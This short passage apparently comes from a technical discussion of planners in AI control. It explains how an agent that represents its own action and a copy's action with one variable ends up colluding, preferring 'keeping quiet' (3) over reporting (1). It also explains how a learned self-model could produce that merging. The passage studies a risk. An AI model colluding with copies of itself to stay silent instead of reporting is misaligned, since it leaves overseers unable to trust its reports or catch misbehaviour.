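The last row would also lead to collusion. If one variable stands for both actions, the planner has no other agent's decision to cut, so it chooses between 3 for keeping quiet and 1 for reporting. A designer who knows about the copy can give its action a separate variable and tag it by hand. A planner that learns its own model might represent both actions with one variable, because the copies have always done the same thing in its data.
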